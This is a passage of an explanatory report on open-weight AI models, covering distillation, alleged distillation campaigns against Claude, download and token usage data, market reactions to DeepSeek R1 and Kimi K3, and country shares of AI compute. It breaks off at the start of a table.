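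The method worked very well with a large base model. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME without seeing any worked examples first. This took 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. When DeepSeek used the method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for a similar number of steps, the model reached 47.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled student, which had been trained to imitate R1. The distilled student also scored higher on the other three tests.

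DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did worse still. They produced no meaningful gain on AIME because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. But size alone does not determine the result, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics reached 22.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version.

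A developer with little computing power therefore gets much more from imitating a strong model than from practising from scratch, and DeepSeek draws the same conclusion. But a developer can imitate only what some model can already do, and DeepSeek adds that advancing beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Reproductions and products

R1 was itself a reproduction of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several laboratories followed with their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

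Groups outside the big laboratories reproduced reasoning training through reinforcement learning and through distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) cites several of these efforts. One, Open-Reasoner-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with open-source tools. Another used what its title calls "simple distillation" to surpass o1-preview, the first public version of o1. Researchers also released data for teaching models to reason. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of 1.2 million prompts and roughly 10 billion tokens.

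Olmo 3, one of the fully open OLMo models, used OpenThoughts in its training recipe. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because the recipe contained other improvements. Some experiments now need very little equipment. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that a researcher can fine-tune on a single graphics processor.

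Fine-tuned open models have also become products, such as Cursor's Composer. Lambert and Brand describe a busy trade in tuning Qwen and GLM models for narrow, high-value tasks, a trade that sped up after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Lambert predicted that further training could make Kimi K3 as good as Claude Opus and GPT at many such tasks.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how much a model can gain from more training. Its starting point was well behind the best American models on cyber tests, and extra late-stage training brought it level with Claude Mythos 5. Anybody could have downloaded the same starting point in July, but Moonshot also had its training tasks and the experience of having built the model.

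American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, did the main training of its trillion-parameter Inkling model independently. It then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way, so the Chinese model was the legal choice. Lambert judged Inkling's scores decent but short of the frontier, which suggests that training on the outputs of a free and fairly strong model is not enough to reach the frontier.

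### Frontier performance on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. This was still Epoch's latest published estimate in October 2026.

The delay can be even shorter on some skills. In January 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.2 percent for o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. The distilled model was further behind R1 on science than on easier mathematics problems. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

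Since then the best open models have become even harder to run on home computers. Kimi K3, for example, has about four times as many parameters as R1. People with ordinary hardware depend on the small models that Alibaba, Google, Meta and others release, which are often distilled from larger ones. The one-year estimate may well still hold for mathematics and short programming tasks, but it is less reliable for work that needs wide knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small distilled models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

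### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Most developers of open models have far less computing power, or compute, than the leading American companies. Epoch AI asks whether a company with a tenth of its rival's compute can catch up by using compute more efficiently. An efficiency improvement narrows the gap only if the leader gains less from it. If both companies become three times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

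Epoch expects innovation to favour the leader if it favours anyone. Testing ideas takes most of the compute at AI laboratories, richer companies can pay more for researchers, and some inventions save proportionally more at larger scale. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models and modern language models built on the Transformer architecture. A follower might still have better ideas. A company with enormous training runs may avoid risky changes because a failed run costs it more, and scarcity encourages efficiency. DeepSeek, for example, has invented several widely admired methods.

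A follower could also replicate the leader's ideas, which spread through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. Epoch cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, within seven months of its release, with little public information. The team's version scored 80.3 percent on one measure, against 90.2 percent for the original. But leaders also learn from followers, especially easily when followers publish their models. Replication also takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to advance, even if the follower understood the idea at once.

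Distillation, the last of the three, is the only one that Epoch thinks clearly favours the follower. The leader has already paid for its strong model, and the follower can buy that model's answers and train on them. Epoch admits that its evidence is patchy, consisting largely of the R1 students, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models, which do slightly worse than the larger models they came from. It guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by far more for a narrow one.

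Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. If distillation triples what the follower gets from its unit, the leader's advantage falls from 10 times to about 3.3 times. If the leader doubles its compute in the meantime, the advantage goes back up to about 6.7 times. To close the gap at the original compute levels, the follower needs a tenfold gain that the leader cannot use.

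This comparison of total compute may understate how much followers have for research. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese laboratories serve far fewer paying customers than OpenAI or Anthropic and so can use more of their hardware for training. They also cite a Moonshot engineer who said that catching up takes fewer resources than pushing the frontier. But Epoch finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they could skip most of those experiments if copying were enough.

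### Distilling with and without the weights

In the technical sense of "distillation", which dates from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The student learns more from these probabilities, such as 60 percent for one word and 30 percent for another, than from the chosen word alone. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now usually use the word for the simpler method of training on a stronger model's text.

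DeepSeek's paper describes the simpler kind of distillation, which trains on the teacher's text, although Epoch AI describes the same experiment as the technical kind. The R1 results are therefore a fair guide to what a follower can get from text alone, if that text includes the teacher's reasoning. Open-weight models don't hide that reasoning, as closed services tend to. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may also be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

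An open teacher is also dependable, and it can produce as many answers as the developer's hardware allows. However, the best open teacher is months behind the frontier. A closed service may offer the newest model, but a developer can distill it only while the company sells access and does not notice the distillation. The accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation from closed models, which would continue even if nobody published weights.

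### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes its targets.

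| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it says resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account it banned. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would recover some of what the service hides. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

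Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the evidence consists of Anthropic's own records, such as internet addresses and details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it cited the campaigns to support the chip export controls it favours. Still, the claims are detailed, and Lambert and Brand, who think people exaggerate the importance of distillation, have no doubt that Chinese laboratories use it.

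Epoch uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange to estimate how much text MiniMax obtained. At that rate, the campaigns would have produced about 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, 34 billion for Moonshot, 130 billion for MiniMax and 288 billion for Alibaba. Every figure except DeepSeek's is well above the 4 billion tokens used to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek's campaign looks too small to account for much of its progress, unless the questions were unusually valuable.

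Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek had addressed an older suspicion about OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. That denial does not cover the later stages of training, where distillation usually happens.

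On 22 July, within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation from Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Kimi K3 had been trained on Fable's outputs. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. China rejected the distillation accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

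One of the two answers from Moonshot's side came from an employee, Randy Xian. He joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and Kimi K3's launch (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The gap is 37 days if counted from 9 June, when Fable 5 first came out. Either period is much too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but long enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stages of training. His argument also doesn't apply to the older Claude models that Moonshot had allegedly used before February.

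Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, gave the other answer in an interview reported by 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. He credited Kimi K3's performance to its original architecture. Moonshot calculates that its design changes make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's official science newspaper, makes the same case and points out that Moonshot published the technical details. This is good evidence that Moonshot does real research, but it doesn't settle the question of distillation, since a company can design its own architecture and still train its model partly on another model's answers.

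### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid advances of the accused laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In February 2026 Lambert likewise thought distillation probably explained much of the catching up, but expected it to matter less as the reinforcement learning stage of training grew. A model improves in that stage by practising, and the teacher's answers mainly help it get started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, goes further, arguing that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

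Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues the opposite. A strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning, so more practice would make the strong model more useful. Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader gives this some support. Lambert replies that the method is impractical at the scale required. Thinking Machines' final run involved roughly 20 to 40 million attempts, and sending that many to a model such as Fable would be slow and extremely expensive. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than one percent of them. But a developer could use a small set of Claude's grades to train a cheaper grader of its own, so Thompson's idea is not ruled out.

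Experiments with teacher models also give reason for caution about how much a model gains from training on another's answers. Lambert reports that the best open datasets for teaching reasoning still use answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly weak Qwen model. Many researchers have tried replacing it with stronger teachers, without clear success. Brand adds that if training on answers from GLM or Kimi were enough, everyone could easily catch up with them. Amazon and other American developers can do this, but their open models still trail the Chinese ones.

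Kimi K3's uneven results are the best argument on the other side. The Decoder suggests that the model's cyber skills lagged because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could use Claude's answers to teach it programming but not attacks. This explanation fits the July results better than the autumn ones, because Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on cyber tests while those skills were still hard to extract from closed services. Moonshot probably taught K3.1 Pro many of them by other means.

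Training on an American model's outputs probably gives Chinese laboratories a modest advantage. Lambert thinks it can save them a few months in a field where an American company has become unusually good. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this shortcut would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Moonshot, whose models have come closest to the frontier, is one of the independents.

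## Usage and market data on open models

Moonshot's models are strong, but relatively few people download them. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about two billion times in the first seven months of 2026. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts that at about 55 times Moonshot's total, so download counts are a poor guide to strength at the frontier. The single-leader prediction depends more on whether open models help other developers reach the frontier, and on whether they take away the revenue that pays for a leader's research.

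### Downloads by country

Four counts of Hugging Face downloads all put China ahead of the United States, but their figures for China's share range from 17 to 56 percent. The lowest figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 851,000 models and the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The Decoder published a table from the same project that gives China a much larger share for 2025.

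Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes 41 percent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5 percent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads for only about 1,500 prominent language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models in that group had 1.15 billion downloads, the American models 723 million, and the European models 163 million.

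| Count | Period | Models included | China | US | China's part of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024–Aug 2025 | All types, created in that period | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Same project, in The Decoder | 2025 | All types, in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Hugging Face | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 | Not stated | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | Nov 2023–Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 35% | 61% |

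The last column shows that the counts are fairly similar on how China compares with the United States. They differ mainly in the share of downloads assigned to neither country. In the lowest count, 33.8 percent of downloads went to models from individuals with no stated affiliation and another 23.8 percent to models from international or online groups. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of downloads, more than all American developers combined. When such a group converts a Qwen model to run on laptops, downloads of that version are counted under the group, not China.

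Hugging Face's figures leave only 22.5 percent for everyone outside the United States and China, so the company probably credits many repackaged models to their original developers. It did this for popular derivatives in a chart in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

Download totals also depend on how repeated downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which gives 2.2 billion downloads over five years. The Decoder's table implies about 6.1 billion in 2025 alone because it uses the site's public counter, which includes repeated downloads by automated systems. Those systems seem to favour companies' models, since the share of unaffiliated individuals is only 13.9 percent in that table.

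Some of the remaining difference comes from the dates the counts cover. According to Lambert and Brand, total downloads of Chinese language models grew almost twelvefold between March 2025 and March 2026, while those of American models grew about fourfold. A count that ends in August 2025 leaves out much of that growth.

### What people download

Most downloads are of small models that have little to do with frontier AI. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads among models with a stated size, while models with more than 100 billion account for about 1 percent. Downloads are also concentrated, with 1.5 percent of repositories, the pages that each hold one model's files, accounting for 99.2 percent of the total. The most popular models are often old. Software developers downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a years-old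 model that helps search engines compare texts, about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

Some of these downloads involve no user. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically fetches a small Meta model called OPT-125M during its software tests. For large models, download counts can understate use. A company can download Kimi K3 once, copy it to a thousand servers and answer millions of requests, and Hugging Face will count one download. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman therefore treats downloads as a sign of developers' activity, not a measure of use in finished products.

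Lambert and Brand correct for model size with their Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the number that the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with 24,000 for the tenth model, so it scored about 7.

American models do better by this measure than in the totals. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days. Qwen's large lead comes from small models. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has 47 percent of all downloads.

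Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody has to make and publish them. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Different definitions may explain much of the difference. In March, Hugging Face found that including every model tagged Qwen raised its count from about 113,000 to more than 200,000.

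Lambert and Brand use a stricter test, which excludes simple format conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share fell to 11 percent.

### Tokens and scientific papers

Companies that host models charge by the token, so token counts measure paid use more closely. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. Lambert and Brand obtained token counts for its ten most used open models each month. The Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

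Customers on OpenRouter also change models quickly. Meta had 37.4 percent of the open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. The phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that had 27.2 percent a month later. In July 2026, the five most used models overall were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

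| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in only six months, even though their own traffic nearly tripled in that time.

However, OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. That is about five times OpenRouter's daily traffic in July. In March, OpenAI's own service for developers processed half of Fireworks' August figure, still far more than OpenRouter sent to all four companies. People who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI don't appear in OpenRouter's data, and those who use a marketplace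 are probably the most willing to shop around.

Scientists have also adopted open models, though unevenly. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for papers that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Software classified each passage to exclude passing mentions and statements about using AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Some compared several model families, so papers that used only one give the clearest evidence of preference. In 2026, 44.0 percent of these single-family papers used an open-weight family, including 22.0 percent that used Qwen. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026.

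Chinese researchers account for a large part of this change. After allowing for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. They chose Chinese open models in 37.1 percent of papers in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent for papers with no visible link to China. The second group was more likely to choose an open model from somewhere else, at 18.5 percent. Dunivin could establish the authors' country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, which is a serious gap in these estimates. Papers also take months to appear, so the study captures little of the effect of recent models such as Kimi K3.

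### Using AI and building it

Nearly all the data on downloads and tokens measure how widely models are used, not how widely the ability to build them has spread, because downloading a model does not provide the means to train its successor. Use could keep spreading indefinitely while only two or three companies were able to train a frontier model.

The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, according to Longpre and colleagues. A small group of well-equipped users moved to very large models while most people kept running small ones. Longpre and colleagues also warn against using a country's share of downloads to measure its geopolitical strength. That caution seems right, since the makers of the strongest open models have seen little adoption. At the start of 2026, Interconnects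 compared the adoption of models from Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax to a rounding error.

There is some evidence that releases also increase the number of builders, though R1's success probably changed what Chinese companies published more than what they were able to build. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the platform in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, after R1, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Baidu, MiniMax and Moonshot had previously kept most of their models closed, but all five companies could already train large models.

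South Korea is a better example of new builders. In 2025 its government chose five organisations to produce competitive national models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once. But a government programme supported the developers, and trending on Hugging Face does not mean a model is close to the frontier.

### Two releases as natural experiments

In October 2026, Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the releases of two strong open models, DeepSeek R1 (20 January 2025) and Kimi K3 (16 July 2026). Such releases are something like natural experiments because they are sudden and outsiders don't arrange them.

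Taboga used a simple event study. It takes a period of a few days in which commentators thought investors had reacted, and calculates the change in closing price from the first day to the last. This change covers one trading day for R1 (Monday 27 January) and two for Kimi K3 (16 and 17 July).

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
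| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 as after Kimi K3, but R1 caused the largest losses among chipmakers and Kimi K3 among other Chinese AI developers.

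These raw price changes do not show what the releases caused. A fuller event study would estimate how much each share normally moves with the market and subtract that. As a crude correction, we can subtract the Nasdaq 100's fall. Nvidia's shares fell 14 percentage points more than the index in January 2025 but only 1.5 points more in July 2026, so the evidence that Kimi K3 hurt Nvidia is weak.

Other news also moved prices. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were revaluing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga points out that such news could have hidden part of a release's effect or exaggerated it, so the price falls do not set an upper limit on that effect.

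The comparison has two more weaknesses. Taboga has no January 2025 prices for Z.ai or MiniMax, so the table cannot show whether R1 would have hurt them too. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading may make prices unreliable.

Kimi K3's weights were also still unpublished in mid-July. Moonshot had promised them for 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Investors were therefore reacting to a strong new service and a promise to release its weights. The table does not separately measure what happened after the release.

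### After DeepSeek R1

R1 alarmed investors mainly because it was cheap. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Because other companies could host the model, competition would keep its price close to the cost of renting chips. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the base model and $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that followed. Outside estimates for earlier models were far higher, such as $79 million for GPT-4. The base model figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have questioned DeepSeek's claims. Investors still concluded that the world might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

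Instead, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) and Taboga describe this as a Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total spending on it. For example, if the price of a task halves and people do three times as many, they spend 50 percent more.

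However, R1 may have had little to do with the increase. SemiAnalysis says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is an exaggeration, since DeepSeek's models accounted for up to 75.6 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. But SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) since launching its programming agent Claude Code in May 2025. Agents use huge numbers of tokens, and the best ones ran on closed models. Nvidia's results are strong evidence that cheap open models did not reduce demand for computing, but much weaker evidence that they increased it.

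American companies responded partly by releasing open models. Besides OpenAI's gpt-oss, Taboga cites Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, although both model families predate R1. A company can give away a small model and still charge for its best one, and Nvidia profits when anyone buys its chips to run an open model.

Prices for frontier models did not collapse. OpenAI's leading model cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025 and $30 in July 2026. The price of Anthropic's leading model rose from $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $50 for Claude Fable 5. Competition from open models may have held both prices down, but customers were still willing to pay high prices for the newest models.

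### After Kimi K3

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, nearly seven times what DeepSeek charged for R1 and 40 percent less than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 also used more tokens per answer than most models. Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5, but only $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

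Taboga's explanation fits the pattern of losses well, although two trading days are little evidence. Kimi K3 gave investors no new reason to think that AI needs fewer chips, but it gave customers another supplier of near-frontier models. Z.ai had been selling the best open model until that week and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they earn most of their money from other products, and their shares hardly moved.

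Rivals responded with new models. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released the fast Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models to release in response to rivals, but Taboga knows of no public evidence for this. The Thinking Machines release in the week of Kimi K3's launch was probably not a reaction, because a company cannot train a trillion-parameter model in a few days. Meta's return to open releases in August could have been a reaction. SemiAnalysis also noticed that AI companies were giving subscribers usage resets, which restore their allowances early and amount to a temporary price cut.

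There is less evidence about how Kimi K3 affected revenue and computing demand. Taboga says demand for AI chips did not fall after either release, but the Nvidia figures in the paper end in April 2026, before Kimi K3 was released. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after the launch suggests the model increased demand for chips, at least at first. SemiAnalysis still put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in late August, five weeks after the launch, but customers with long contracts had little chance to leave by then.

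### Can open models take away the profits that pay for a lead?

Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company can recover the cost only if customers pay more for the model than it costs to run. If a nearly equal model is free to download, competing hosts push the price of using it down towards the cost of the hardware, and the developer of the better model may have to cut its own price. It could then be unable to afford the research that put it ahead. Axios makes a version of this argument, pointing out that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

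Some customers have switched to open models. The American start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Most office work doesn't need the best model, and an investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests.

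Even that prediction would leave room for very profitable closed models, because the remaining 5 percent would include the hardest and most valuable tasks. Token shares can also understate closed models' share of spending. In a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, which Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Closed models had about 80 percent of the tokens, which at those prices means about 97 percent of the spending. At the same prices, a 23 percent share of tokens in July 2026 would still have meant about 71 percent of the spending. The actual share of spending is uncertain because prices have changed and some of the other models were also closed, but it is probably much higher than 23 percent.

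That study also estimated that open models achieved about 90 percent of closed models' performance, and that switching to them could save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Taboga offers several reasons why customers are reluctant to switch. People usually buy a complete service, such as a programming agent connected to their files, and a downloaded model is only one part of that. Changing suppliers takes work. Banks and hospitals want a company that will accept legal responsibility for their data, and some hesitate to buy from a Chinese supplier because Chinese law can require it to cooperate with state intelligence.

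The last ten percent of performance may also be worth a lot. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. They credited Anthropic's products for part of this preference and thought benchmarks were an imperfect guide to real tasks.

Taboga compares open models to the free software of the 1990s. Free programs for running websites helped the commercial internet grow, and companies then bought more databases and cloud computing. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now sells access to it. On this view, open models move profits from one part of the industry to another. Taboga acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because companies spend heavily to train open models and publish them for strategic reasons. Without a sponsor, volunteers could maintain Linux but not train the next Kimi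 model.

The evidence up to August 2026 suggests that open models had not yet removed the leaders' income. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than 200 times the $300 million that Moonshot reportedly had in June. But neither Taboga nor the free part of SemiAnalysis' article gives the closed companies' margins, so these figures don't establish how profitable they were. The closed companies' sales also grew while they had the best models on the market, so the data can't show what would happen if an open model matched theirs and kept pace.

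Companies may already have less time to charge a premium for a new model. Since agents became the main product, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days before that. A company that must replace its best model this often has less time to recover the cost of each one, although frequent releases also make it harder for followers to catch up.

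Other followers may be in the greatest danger. Z.ai and MiniMax lost a far larger share of their market value than any American company did when Kimi K3 appeared, and they have much less income to pay for their next models. If strong open releases keep taking customers from independent laboratories like these, the number of competitors near the frontier could fall while the leaders remain rich. The survivors in China might then be large groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, which can pay for AI research out of their other businesses.

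## Counts of compute, capital and developers

Anyone counting the competitors at the frontier has to decide what to do with the small ones. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which is too much to ignore but far from an equal share. Economists deal with such cases by calculating an effective number of competitors, which gives large competitors more weight than small ones:

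N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one competitor's share of the total. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, so N is 1 divided by 0.38, or about 2.6. Three equal companies would give exactly 3. If one company had 98 percent and two others had 1 percent each, N would be about 1.04.

### Compute by country

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) defines it as the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. A Google chip that does 2.3 times as many of these calculations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

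According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The squares of those two shares add to 0.528. The other 18 percent adds almost nothing if many countries share it and 0.032 if one country has it all, so N is between 1.8 and 1.9. The table compares this range with the two counts Segal gives in support of a bipolar world.

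| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Performance of computing clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Notable models (US, China and Europe only) | 2024 | 69% | 26% | 5% | 1.8 |

All three results are a little under 2, but they describe different situations. The United States had about seven times as much compute as China but only 2.7 times as many notable models. The effective numbers are similar because much of the compute outside the United States is spread over countries other than China, which offsets China's smaller share. An effective number near 2 therefore doesn't prove there are two equal rivals. If we count only the compute in the United States and China, the effective number falls to 1.27.

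The Chinese share is also the least certain number in the table. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
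|---|---|---|
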